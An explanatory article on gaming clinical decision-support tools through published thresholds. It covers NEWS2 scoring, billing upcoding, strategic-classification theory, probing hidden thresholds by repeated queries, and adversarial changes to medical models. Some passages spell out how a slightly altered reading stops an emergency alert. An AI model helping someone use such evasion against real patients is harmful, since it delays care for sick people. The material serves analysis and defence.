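# Gaming clinical AI through its published thresholds: evidence, testing and disclosure

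## How clinical tools use thresholds, and who might game them

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians, patients or payers (usually insurers or government programmes) a score, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Some tools only add up points for a few vital signs, while others run a machine-learning model over much of the electronic health record. The *Sepsis ImmunoScore* entry in AccessGUDID, a US government device database, describes the general type as a program that takes in records or typed information and returns reminders, suggested doses or a risk score to the professional looking after the patient.

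Most such tools use a decision threshold, the score at which the output changes, for example from no alert to an alert. An escalation rule determines when a case must go to a person or to more urgent care, and it usually depends on one or more thresholds. The margin is the distance between a patient's score and the threshold. When the margin is small, a slight change in the input can change what happens to the patient.

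Gaming means changing the information that goes into a tool, without changing the patient's condition, to get a preferred output. Many thresholds and escalation rules are public, so the people who supply the information often know which value would produce the output they want. Much of the real-world evidence comes from simple scores and payment rules. Research on machine-learning tools has so far consisted mostly of laboratory results and arguments.

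### What a threshold trades off

The scores of patients who will get worse overlap with the scores of patients who won't, so any threshold misclassifies some patients. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of true cases that a tool flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and raising it does the reverse.

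Sadanandan (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, publishes a full set of these figures for a machine-learning research model tested on past records from one American hospital. Every hour, the model estimates the chance that an intensive-care patient will die, start drugs to support blood pressure or go on a ventilator within the next 24 hours. At a threshold of 0.47, it caught 6,193 of 23,273 deterioration events, or 26.6%. These events are hourly samples, so one patient's deterioration can count several times. Precision was 25.1%, or about three false alerts for every true one. Specificity was 97.7%, but only 2.8% of the hourly samples came before an event, so even a small error rate among the rest produced many false alarms. Sadanandan chose 0.47 because it gave the best balance of precision and recall on a separate validation set.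 A hospital more worried about missed cases than false alarms would choose a lower threshold.

How much lower depends partly on staffing. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, simulated a sepsis warning system that the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals were considering. A machine-learning model would put high-scoring patients on a watch list, and one physician assistant, who covers about 200 patients a shift, would work through it. Flagging the top fifth of scores caught 66% of the sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 19% of the other patients. Flagging the top two fifths caught 78% and wrongly flagged 39%. When the assistant has time for only a few checks, the extra flags take checks away from patients who need them. Chan and colleagues were considering honest flags, but a flag that somebody engineered would use up a check in the same way.

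Their threshold is also a rank, so whether a patient gets a flag depends on who else is in the hospital that day. An outsider therefore has no fixed number to aim at, unlike with most published rules.

### One breath a minute

The British bedside score NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, shows how little it can take to cross a fixed threshold. It uses no machine learning, and a nurse can work it out on paper. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) gives each of six vital signs 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen.

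| Sign | Reading | Band on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 25 a minute | 25 or more | 3 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94–95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 95 a minute | 91–110 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.3 °C | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

A NEWS2 score of 7 is the threshold for an emergency response. The Royal College of Nursing's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) for adults* lists the steps in that response: continuous monitoring, an immediate call to a doctor at specialist-registrar level or above, an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills, and consideration of a move to a high-dependency or intensive-care unit.

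Now suppose the nurse writes 24 for the breathing rate. A rate from 21 to 24 earns 2 points, so the total drops to 6 and the patient gets the urgent response instead, despite being just as ill as before. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), that response still includes observations at least every hour and an urgent assessment by a clinician or team competent in acute illness, but it doesn't automatically bring the critical-care team.

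The same difference of one breath a minute can matter more when a patient's other signs are normal. A rate of 25 then scores 3, which the College calls a "red score", and leads to hourly observations and a prompt medical review. A rate of 24 scores 2, which requires observations at least every four to six hours.

Recording 24 is tempting because it is so close to the true rate of 25. Manipulation cost is the effort, money or risk that a person bears to change an input by a given amount. Here it is close to nothing, because nobody could show afterwards that the patient took 25 breaths in that minute and not 24. If the true rate had been 32, the recorded value would have to be wrong by eight breaths to get the same result, and the next person to take observations might well notice.

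The risk of death also rises fairly gently around a score of 7, although the response changes abruptly there. Among 2,003 patients with sepsis, the College reports that 11.3% of those whose first score was 5 or 6 died within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of those whose first score was 7 or 8. Any rule with a cut-off treats some very similar patients differently, so people who care about the response have a reason to care about a one-point difference in score.

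A related problem has already arisen with NEWS. Some patients with chronic lung disease do best at an oxygen saturation of 88–92%, and the original score could give them 5 points for low saturation and extra oxygen combined. Users of the score told the College that this might encourage staff to turn up the oxygen to lower the total, which can cause a dangerous build-up of carbon dioxide in these patients. The incentive to lower the score is the same as in gaming, but this isn't gaming as defined above, because the oxygen does change the patient's body.

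The College's remedy was a second saturation scale on which 88–92% scores 0. It allowed this scale only if a blood-gas test has confirmed the condition and a competent clinician records the decision in the notes. These safeguards are worth having because, on the second scale, the patient in the table would score 0 for a saturation of 94% on air, and the total would again be 6.

### How thresholds become public

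The NEWS2 thresholds are public. The Royal College of Physicians gives away its charts without copyright restrictions, and the North West Ambulance Service's website carries a copy of the College's 2017 chart, *The NEWS scoring system*. The College's *NEWS observation chart* (2022) uses the same bands for breathing rate. The College also asks hospitals that move to electronic records not to change the scoring or the alert thresholds. It wants a score to mean the same thing to staff when they change hospitals, and keeping the chart secret would defeat that purpose.

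Thresholds for machine-learning tools become public through research papers, which print operating points, as Sadanandan does, and sometimes release the code. A bare number like 0.47 is less useful to a would-be manipulator than a NEWS2 band, because working out where a given patient stands requires the model itself. The number also depends on how the model's probabilities are scaled. Sadanandan tried a standard rescaling that makes them more realistic without changing the order in which the model ranks patients. By arithmetic from the published scaling factor, the same cut-off would then be about 0.39.

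Regulators publish summaries of the devices they clear, and some are legally required to. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has published one for Sepsis ImmunoScore, a machine-learning tool that sorts patients by their risk of sepsis. The summary lists misclassification as a health risk, since placing a patient in too high a category can lead to unnecessary treatment and too low a category can delay treatment. The tool uses up to 22 predetermined inputs from the patient's health record, according to the device record reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*.

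*FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, a research article on the same product, reports a likelihood ratio for each of its four risk levels. The ratio compares how often a result occurs in patients with sepsis and in patients without it, and ranges from 0.1 for "low" to 8.3 for "very high". In the hospitals used for external validation, none of the low-risk patients died in hospital, while 18.2% of the very-high-risk patients did. A reader of these figures can tell how much a change of category would affect a patient's apparent risk, even without being able to compute a score.

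Payers publish their criteria for a different reason, to show doctors what an insurer or government programme will cover. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on AI in eye medicine, describes official guidelines that require coverage of a procedure once the patient meets set conditions. If one of the conditions is a measurement, the clinic can learn from the guideline which reading will secure payment.

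Computer-security researchers would call an attack on NEWS2 a white-box attack, because the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. Opacity, which means keeping the rule or its threshold secret from the people it governs, prevents white-box attacks, but people can still use trial and error. Researchers in strategic classification, the theory of decision rules applied to people who alter their data in response to the rule, study whether opacity helps overall.

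### Setting off a response, and stopping one

People can game a threshold to trigger a response or to avoid one. Evasion means gaming that prevents an alert or escalation that the true facts would have triggered.

Triggering a false alert and evading a warranted one do different kinds of harm. A false alert on a ward brings someone to the bedside who will look at the patient and probably measure again, so staff tend to discover the error. The harm falls on the staff and on whoever was next in the queue. Evasion brings no one to the bedside, so the patient carries the risk, and the next chance to catch it may be hours away. All else equal, I expect evasion to be more dangerous and harder to find.

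### The argument from medical billing

The best-known argument that people have a motive to game clinical AI comes from American medical billing. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) began with the finding that small, deliberate changes to an input can flip the output of nearly every kind of machine-learning model, including medical image classifiers that some of the group had attacked in 2018. They then looked for people in health care with a reason to make such changes.

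In the United States, a doctor or hospital sends the payer a set of codes for each visit. The payer approves or refuses the claim with the help of automated fraud detectors, which increasingly use machine learning. The two have opposing financial interests in the decision, and the provider chooses the codes it is based on. Finlayson and colleagues point out that providers already shape the codes and other billing details to their advantage. Some upcode, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed, and some anaesthetists exaggerate their hours. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020*, a review of the fraud literature, describes a tetanus booster billed as an office visit, with a code for back pain that the patient denied having.

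In their most interesting example, the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because payers were likely to refuse that combination. It recommended using the codes for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead. Every code on the resulting claim is true, but the doctor has left out another true code because of the payer's rule.

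The article then describes how people might game such systems in the future. If an insurer required a photograph of a mole to pass a cancer classifier before it paid for removal, a fraudster might first submit a photograph of another patient's mole. Once the insurer checked identities, the fraudster might instead submit a subtly altered photograph of the right mole. A doctor might also try to help a patient who seems to need an opioid by looking for codes or phrases that get the prescription past the payer's risk model. A company whose drug trial relies on an algorithm's measurements might alter the readings taken after treatment.

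The billing evidence supports the claim about motive and the claim that crude manipulation of payment rules is common. It doesn't show anyone attacking a clinical model, and Finlayson and colleagues say that cutting-edge attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a review from the same year, called the threat "somewhat theoretical at present".

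The lead author was more cautious still in a companion piece, *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (Finlayson, 2019). He wrote that such attacks were nowhere close to the biggest concern about machine learning in medicine, and that the image scenarios were hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator using image models for approvals. He thought the useful test was whether the person who sends in the data wants something different from the person who runs the algorithm. He conceded that in many applications the answer "may simply be 'no.'"

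Billing differs greatly from bedside care on that test, because it offers both a financial reward for gaming a tool and repeated chances to learn how. Clinicians told Finlayson that insurers give them no formal feedback on why claims fail, but a billing office that submits claims regularly can still learn from the refusals, which amounts to a slow black-box attack. A nurse filling in a NEWS2 chart can see the whole rule, but no payment depends on the total. The argument therefore applies well to tools that approve payment, but much less to tools that only call for help.

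*The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, supports one part of the forecast with evidence that payers' detectors have improved. It describes systems that compare the doctor's notes with the billed services and flag mismatches, and it cites reductions of up to 20–30% in fraudulent claims. It provides little evidence on whether providers have begun to attack these systems.

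### What each party can change

Clinicians have the most opportunity to game a threshold because they take the readings, write the notes and choose the codes. They could push a score up to get a patient seen sooner or a treatment approved, or keep it down to save work. The Royal College of Physicians cites an analysis in which about 20% of observation sets in a typical large hospital reached a NEWS score of 5 or more, and about 10% reached 7 or more. Each of those scores calls for more frequent observations and more staff time.

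Hospitals act through policy. They hire coders, design note templates and, where the supplier allows it, set the threshold. Finlayson puts hospital spending on billing at up to $99,000 per physician per year, which suggests how much hospitals value careful coding. Hospitals might also want fewer recorded alarms to look better, though this is a guess based on their incentives.

Payers seldom need to change a tool's inputs, because they control the rule. An insurer that wants to approve fewer claims can move the threshold, and if the rule is secret, nobody outside the company may notice. This falls outside the definition of gaming, but the effect on a patient who is refused treatment is the same.

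Patients control what they say about their symptoms and history, and any readings they take at home, but they have much less control over a blood test. A patient might overstate pain to get an earlier appointment, or understate drinking or drug use to avoid a lasting label. These motives are plausible more than documented. Finlayson and colleagues discuss providers, payers and companies, but do not treat patients as manipulators.

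Intruders, people with no proper access to the system, could in principle change any stored value or the model itself. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, a laboratory study, lists drug companies, healthcare providers and various other groups or individuals among those who might exploit such weaknesses. Finlayson thought it unlikely that anyone would hack diagnostic tools to hurt patients, and compared the risk to pacemaker hacking, which had been possible for more than a decade but which few people had tried. The analogy is reasonable for attacks meant to harm patients, but an intruder after money might behave differently.

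### Error, advocacy and gaming

Nobody can tell from a recorded breathing rate of 24 why that value was entered. A nurse who counts breaths for half a minute and doubles the result can write 24 or 26 but never 25. Another may have been interrupted and guessed. Neither is gaming, which means choosing a value for its effect on the output. The College redesigned its chart so that each row shows a range of values. The change was meant to reduce confusion at the boundaries, and it helps only with honest mistakes.

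Hamsa Bastani, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who has studied the manipulation of healthcare systems, made the same distinction in HealthExec's *Harvard, MIT researchers warn of adversarial attacks in AI*: "Some of the behavior is unintentional, but not all of it." A density test looks for a suspicious excess of recorded values on one side of a threshold. It can detect an unusual pattern across thousands of records, but it can't establish the motive, because the habit of doubling a half-minute count would also produce an excess of readings at 24.

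Advocacy is harder to distinguish from gaming, because the advocate wants a particular output. NEWS2 gives doctors an honest way to act on their concern, since the College says it should always override the score when a professional thinks a patient needs more urgent care. A doctor who distrusts a total of 6 can call the emergency team and write down why, which keeps the chart accurate and shows the next reader that a person made a judgement. A doctor who changes a respiratory rate of 24 to 25 to get the same team has gamed the score, however good the reason, and has left a false reading for whoever checks the trend later. A patient who invents a symptom is also gaming, but one who mentions a symptom they had forgotten is supplying a missing fact.

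The Endocrine Society's advice falls awkwardly between these cases, as does a dermatologist's choice to photograph a mole from the angle that suits the classifier when any angle is allowed. Both involve choosing the input for its effect on the output, so both count as gaming under the definition used here, even though neither involves a false statement. Whether they are wrong depends a good deal on whether the rule would otherwise have refused care that the patient should have had.

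## Theory: does publishing a rule make it easier to game?

Publishing a rule generally makes it easier to game, because people can see how much they have to change to meet it. This doesn't necessarily make a tool's decisions worse, and in some models hiding the rule does more damage than publishing it. The effect depends largely on whether the designer has already adjusted the threshold to allow for gaming. The work in this section is mathematical and describes no particular clinical tool. Where researchers tested it on real data, they used data from loans and online reviews, not from patients.

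### The basic model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the theory its standard form, starting from an example in school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might want to count them. Once parents find out, they can buy books that nobody will read, and the count stops being informative.

The model is a game with two moves. The designer first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each person. Each person then sees the rule and may change their data before the designer applies it. Changing the data takes effort or money, and both sides know how much. The designer wants each decision to be correct for the person's original data, while the person wants to be accepted without spending too much of either.

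Someone whom the rule already accepts has no reason to change anything. Anyone else looks for the cheapest change that would get them accepted, and makes it only if it costs less than acceptance is worth.

Suppose a tool scores patients from 0 to 30 for a treatment, and patients with a true score of 15 or more need it. The designer publishes a threshold of 15. For each patient, getting the treatment is worth the effort of inflating their score by three points, but not four. Patients with true scores of 12, 13 and 14 then raise their scores to 15 and get a treatment they don't need. A patient at 11 doesn't, because they would have to add four points.

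A designer who anticipates this can raise the threshold to 18. Patients at 12 to 14 can then no longer reach it, but patients at 15 to 17 can add one to three points and get their treatment.

| True score | Needs treatment? | Threshold 15, everyone games | Threshold 18, everyone games | Threshold 18, everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or less | No | No treatment | No treatment | No treatment |
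| 12–14 | No | **Treatment** | No treatment | No treatment |
| 15–17 | Yes | Treatment | Treatment, after inflating the score | **No treatment** |
| 18 or more | Yes | Treatment | Treatment | Treatment |

(Bold marks a wrong decision.)

If everyone games, the higher threshold gets every decision right. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this for what they call separable costs. Roughly, each possible record has a number, and moving from one record to another costs the difference between their numbers, or nothing if the new record's number is lower. The designer's best rule is then a single threshold on that number, set higher than it otherwise would be by the value of being accepted.

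The last column of the table is a problem because the model leaves out honest patients. At a threshold of 18, a patient with a true score of 16 whose nurse records 16 loses a treatment they need. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) argue that more cautious thresholds like this benefit the institution at the expense of the people it judges. They measure the harm by the "social burden", the least effort a qualified person must make to be accepted. In the example, this burden is zero at a threshold of 15 and as much as three points at a threshold of 18. Even if every patient at 16 were willing to exaggerate, the tool would give them the right answer only when somebody falsified their record.

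A designer who expects staff to evade alerts by understating warning scores would lower the alert threshold rather than raise it. Honestly completed charts would then trigger extra false alerts.

The assumption that costs are separable is also questionable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that under separable costs, moving between any two records is free in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic. Writing 24 breaths for a true 25 takes a nurse about as much effort as writing 25 for a true 24. Without the assumption, finding even a nearly optimal rule becomes NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also states that the best rule cannot be found efficiently in general, and considers the weaker goal of a local optimum. This difficulty matters little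 for a single score, where a designer can try all 31 cut-offs, but it could matter for a machine-learning model with dozens of inputs.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how hard it would be for a spammer to change each feature of a review, then simulated the changes. Their rule outperformed a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and when those estimates were somewhat wrong. Because the spammers' responses were simulated, the experiment is better evidence about the method than about how people behave.

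### The price of opacity

An alternative to raising the threshold is to leave it at 15 and keep it secret. Hardt and colleagues wrote that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. They allowed that secrecy might be necessary in some cases.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, modelled what happens when people have to guess the rule. Each person sees a sample of past cases with the decisions, estimates the rule from them, and games that estimate. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people respond to their estimate minus the error rate when they respond to the real rule. If it is positive, the designer would have made fewer errors by publishing the rule.

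The treatment score shows how this can go either way. Suppose that everyone games as before, but they all guess the threshold slightly wrong.

| Real threshold | Patients know it | They guess one point too low | They guess one point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12–14 wrongly treated | No mistakes | 13–14 wrongly treated |
| 18 | No mistakes | 15–17 wrongly refused | 15 wrongly refused |

Hiding the threshold helps when it is 15. Patients who believe it is 14 inflate their scores only to 14 and are correctly refused, because they don't need the treatment. But when the threshold is 18, hiding it harms patients who believe it is 17. Those at 15 and 16 inflate their scores only to 17, and those at 17 see no need to inflate theirs, so a one-point error in belief denies patients at all three scores the treatment they need.

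This happens because a threshold raised to allow for gaming only works if qualified people game it accurately. They aim to just reach the threshold, since going further would waste effort, so if they underestimate it even slightly, they all fail. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result changes in this way the enlargement set, and prove that everyone in it would have been accepted under a published rule but is rejected under the hidden one.

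They also give a condition that guarantees a positive price:

*share of people in the enlargement set > 2 × (lowest achievable error + the designer's learning error)*

Both errors refer to a published rule that people game, and the learning error is how far the designer's own rule falls short of the best one. The factor of two comes from counting. Every changed result either creates a mistake or corrects one, and hiding the rule can't correct more mistakes than the published rule makes. If the published rule gets 5% of people wrong, at most 5% of results can change for the better. So if more than 10% of results change, more than half of the changes are new mistakes, and total error rises.

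The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, and it is harder to meet when a tool is inaccurate. A tool that gets 15% of patients wrong at best would need an enlargement set of more than 30% for the theorem to apply. Many clinical predictions are hard enough for this to be a real limitation.

A more important limitation is that Ghalme and colleagues assume a designer who hides the rule but sets it as though people knew it, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. They also analyse a designer who can predict exactly how people will respond to the hidden rule, and this designer can again learn a nearly optimal rule. The damage in the main model therefore comes from the designer's ignorance of what people believe. The theorem is a good argument against combining secrecy with a raised threshold, but a much weaker one against hiding a threshold that nobody has raised, such as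 Sadanandan's threshold of 0.47 for intensive-care patients, which makes no allowance for gaming.

Ghalme and colleagues first tested their theory on artificial data, with people spread along a bell curve and the top half qualified. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when each person saw only a few past decisions. It levelled off at about 30 points once each person saw 100 decisions, even though their estimates of the rule were very close by then. The set-up implies that about 48% of the population were qualified but below the raised threshold, so they all needed to estimate it well to be accepted.

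The effect was smaller on 20,222 loan applications from the American lending site Prosper. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few past decisions, and still by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. When applicants had little information, roughly half of the qualified people who would have got a loan under a published rule were refused under the hidden one. One simulated applicant would have been approved on her true details, but nearly everyone she knew on the site had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was refused. These results help show how errors spread, but the applicants' responses were simulated, and decisions were judged against the site's own risk rating, not whether people repaid.

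### Rules that change over time

Ghalme and colleagues treat the rule as fixed. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), the designer can revise the rule as cases come in. People can't see the current rule, but they know the earlier ones and respond to a weighted average of them, with recent rules counting for more. University applicants do something like this when they look up last year's cut-off.

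In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the designer's mistakes by roughly one of two factors. The first is 1/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly people forget old rules. If γ is 0.9, the factor is about 10. When the designer replaces a wrong rule with the right one, people go on gaming the old rule for about ten more rounds, and the new rule can produce mistakes throughout that time.

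The second factor is the number of different true records that people could alter to look the same. If a nurse can shift a breathing rate by one breath either way, a recorded 24 could have been 23, 24 or 25, so the factor is 3. Secrecy makes it harder for the designer to learn from rejected records. People who know the rule and can't meet it have no reason to change their records, so the designer sees the true ones. If they have to guess the rule, they may alter their records and still be rejected, and the designer then can't tell what the true records were.

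Shao and colleagues assume that at least one rule available to the designer would classify everyone correctly once people respond to it. Typical warning scores don't meet this condition, because any threshold misclassifies some patients. Shao and colleagues also assume that the designer never randomises, and they count mistakes in the worst case, which an ordinary hospital may never meet. The problem with old rules applies only when rules change, so it is plausible for an insurer that rewrites its coverage criteria every year, but it hardly matters for NEWS2, whose breathing-rate bands are stable.

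### Releasing part of a rule

A designer can also disclose only part of a rule, such as which inputs count but not where the threshold is. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of partial disclosure. Everyone starts with the same probabilities for which rule is in force. The designer then releases a list of possible rules that must include the real one. People rule out any rule that isn't on the list and decide whether gaming is worth it, given their chance of success.

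In one of their examples, people are spread evenly between 0 and 2, those above 1.9 are qualified, and acceptance is worth one unit of movement. The best published threshold is 2, but everyone above 1 will move to reach it, including many unqualified people, so accuracy is only 55%. Now suppose the threshold is still 2, but people think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Reaching 2 rather than 1.8 adds 10 percentage points to their chance of acceptance, which is worth 0.1 units of movement. Qualified people are less than 0.1 away from 2, so they move there. Unqualified people stop short of 2 because getting there would take at least 0.1 more movement. Only qualified people are accepted, and accuracy rises to 100%.

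The example is a little misleading as an argument for partial release. People already considered only those two thresholds possible, so they learn nothing new from a list of both, and the designer could have got the same result by publishing nothing.

Another construction in the paper makes a better case. The real threshold is two thirds of a unit above the point where people become qualified, and acceptance is again worth one unit. If people know the threshold, unqualified people up to a third of a unit below the qualifying point will find it worthwhile to pass. If the designer says nothing, people give the real threshold only a 50% chance and the other possibilities are far out of reach, so some qualified people decide not to try. But if the designer releases a list that raises their confidence to exactly two thirds, the qualified people make the effort and nobody else does. Cohen and colleagues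 use this construction to show that finding the best list is NP-hard in general. A hospital would also need to know what everyone believes, and it is hard to see how it would find out.

Vague beliefs about the threshold can also stop gaming altogether. Suppose patients in the treatment example think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 12 to 18. Each added point then raises their chance of treatment by a sixth, which is worth about half a point of effort. That is less than the effort of adding the point, so nobody inflates anything. Every decision is correct if the real threshold is 15, but if it is 18, the patients at 15 to 17 go without treatment. This is the best theoretical argument for secrecy, and it holds only if the designer hasn't raised the threshold and people really have no idea where it is.

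The paper's most useful result for policy is that publishing the rule in full gives the fewest wrong rejections of qualified people, whatever people believe, while releasing nothing never gives more wrong acceptances than publishing in full. A payer therefore has a reason to publish if it worries mainly about refusing necessary treatment, and a reason not to if it worries mainly about paying for unnecessary treatment.

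With evasion, people want the system to give no alert, so a wrong acceptance means that a sick patient triggers no alert. For this more dangerous error, the same theorem favours secrecy, but only if the model's assumptions hold, including a single threshold and shared beliefs. The theorem also leaves out the practical reasons for publishing a bedside score. Policies for staged disclosure, discussed under regulation, have to weigh those reasons against the case for secrecy.

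### How long a threshold stays secret

Secrecy works in these models only while people can't test the rule. Suppose a tool gives a consistent yes or no, and someone can vary one input while holding the rest fixed. If they query the middle of the remaining range each time, each answer rules out about half the possible thresholds, so seven queries are enough to find a threshold among 100 steps. In general, the number needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, rounded up. The 31 possible cut-offs on the treatment score would take five queries. Making a scale finer does very little to protect the threshold, since even 1,000 steps would take only ten.

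People can also pool what they see. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German campaign that collected credit reports from volunteers to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company.

The calculation fails when its conditions don't hold:

- **The answers are partly random.** If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%. The searcher has to repeat queries and take a majority. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) analyses rules that accept people with some probability instead of giving a fixed answer. A hospital would find it hard to defend a sepsis alert that was random on purpose.
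- **The threshold moves.** With a ranked list like the NewYork-Presbyterian one, an answer from Monday may not hold on Tuesday.
- **The response isn't one-directional.** NEWS2 gives points for breathing too slowly as well as too fast. Halving the range assumes a single crossing point and can miss one of two.
- **The inputs interact.** Seven queries find the crossing point for one input on one record. Doing the same for 22 inputs takes 154 queries, and in a machine-learning model each answer may change when the other inputs do.
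- **Queries are slow, expensive or visible.** A claim may take weeks to come back, and a run of nearly identical submissions is easy to notice if somebody is looking.

Most of these obstacles make the search harder but not impossible. The last one probably matters most in practice, and it depends on how the owner runs the tool, not on whether they have published the rule. A tool that anyone can use at home without an account offers almost no protection, while a bedside tool that accepts only readings from a logged-in nurse offers quite a lot.

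### Do the assumptions hold in medicine?

Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone knows the rule and responds to it perfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, object that this predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that researchers often don't see. In the treatment example, under their assumption, a published threshold of 15 should leave no recorded scores from 12 to 14 and a large heap at exactly 15. Real people misread rules, don't care enough, or are honest. Podimata (2025), in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, agrees that people seldom have full information about the rule, and adds that no model of partial information has become standard. The assumption fits a nurse holding a NEWS2 chart reasonably well, but fits a patient who has never heard of NEWS2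 very badly.

Wrong beliefs about a rule matter more in medicine than in lending because patients may act on them in ways that harm their own care. A patient who wrongly thinks that mentioning anxiety will get their chest pain taken less seriously might not tell the doctor about the anxiety. Withholding it gains them nothing under the real rule and leaves the doctor with less information. This harm is not included in the models, which measure only whether the decision was right.

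Access to information is also unequal. A patient usually sees only their own decision, while the billing office of a large hospital may see thousands a month. In the loan experiment, well-informed applicants guessed the hidden rule better and poorly connected ones lost out. If the same holds in health care, secrecy would do little to stop the organisations best able to game a payment rule, and patients and small clinics would receive most of the wrong refusals. As far as the theoretical literature shows, nobody has tested this with clinical tools, but it is probably the most serious objection to relying on secrecy for payment decisions.

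Inflating a score also takes a hospital less effort per case than it takes a patient acting alone, because a hospital can change a note template once and affect every later patient. If each point added to the treatment score takes the hospital a third as much effort, it can add nine points for the same gain, compared with a patient's three. It can then lift anyone with a true score of 9 or more to the threshold of 18. To keep out the hospital's unnecessary cases, the designer would have to raise the threshold to 24. Patients acting alone could then reach it only from 21 upwards, and those with true scores from 15 to 20 would lose their treatment even if they were willing to exaggerate, so no single threshold suits both groups. Medicare coding, covered later with the statistics on deployed rules, is a natural place to look for gaming by large organisations.

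People also differ in which output they want, and *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* extends the basic model to allow for this. The extension is essential in medicine, because one patient may exaggerate symptoms to get a bed while another plays them down to go home. Raising the threshold to stop the first patient makes it easier for the second to go home.

### Gaming and real improvement

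The basic model treats every change that people make in response to a rule as gaming, which is often wrong in medicine. It does so because the designer judges people by their original data. If a clinic publishes the blood pressure at which it will go ahead with an operation, a patient may take their tablets more reliably and arrive with a lower reading. The published threshold has then helped to lower the patient's actual risk.

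Podimata separates causal features, which change the true outcome when a person changes them, from proxy features, which are only correlated with it. For example, stopping smoking changes a causal feature, while falsely telling the clinic you have stopped changes only the record. Publishing a rule that relies on causal features can do some good because people learn what would help them, and keeping the rule secret loses that benefit.

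A real change in a patient's body isn't always an improvement. Paracetamol can bring a temperature of 38.3 °C back to normal and take a point off a NEWS2 total while the infection continues. Like turning up the oxygen to lower the original NEWS score, this isn't gaming as defined here, but it breaks the link between the score and the risk it is supposed to measure. A physical change therefore counts as an improvement only if it also alters the outcome that the tool predicts.

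Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024), in *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*, tried to build that check into software that advises people how to get a better result from a classifier. Such software looks for small changes that flip the decision. Attackers use the same kind of search to fool classifiers, so the advice may change the classifier's decision without changing anything in the real world. They added a second model, trained to predict whether two records belong to the same class. If the first model assigns the altered record to a new class but the second predicts that it still belongs to the same class as the original, the software rejects the advice. The method needs both records. The software has them, but a hospital that receives a gamed record usually has only the altered version, unless someone took an earlier reading.

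They also note that a threshold can overlook a large real improvement. Raising a cancer patient's chance of survival from 15% to 40% is well worth doing, but a classifier that predicts the more likely outcome would predict death in both cases. In the earlier treatment example, a patient who reaches 14 through honest effort is refused treatment, just like a patient at 5, while a patient with a true score of 14 who falsely adds one point gets treated.

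## Laboratory attacks on models that read images, records and monitors

The theory assumes that people can find the easiest change that gets them past a threshold. Since 2018, security researchers have calculated such changes for models that read medical images, hospital records and heart signals. Most were machine-learning models that the researchers had trained themselves on past data. The exception is a set of bedside heart alarms, which follow a short published rule. None of the attacks targeted a tool that was being used to make decisions about patients.

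### Finding the smallest change

A hypothetical model estimates a patient's risk of getting worse from their breathing rate and their blood level of lactate, a substance that builds up in severe illness. It is a logistic model, so it adds up the weighted inputs to get the log-odds and then converts these into a probability.

*log-odds = 0.15 × breathing rate + 0.6 × lactate − 6.1*

*risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))*

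The tool sends an alert when the risk is 27% or more, which corresponds to log-odds of about −1.

| (All numbers invented) | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 28 a minute | 34 a minute |
| Lactate | 2.5 mmol/L | 4.0 mmol/L |
| Estimated risk | 40% | 80% |
| Margin, in log-odds | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| To stop the alert with breathing rate alone | 4 breaths lower | 16 breaths lower |
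| With lactate alone | 1.0 lower | 4.0 lower |
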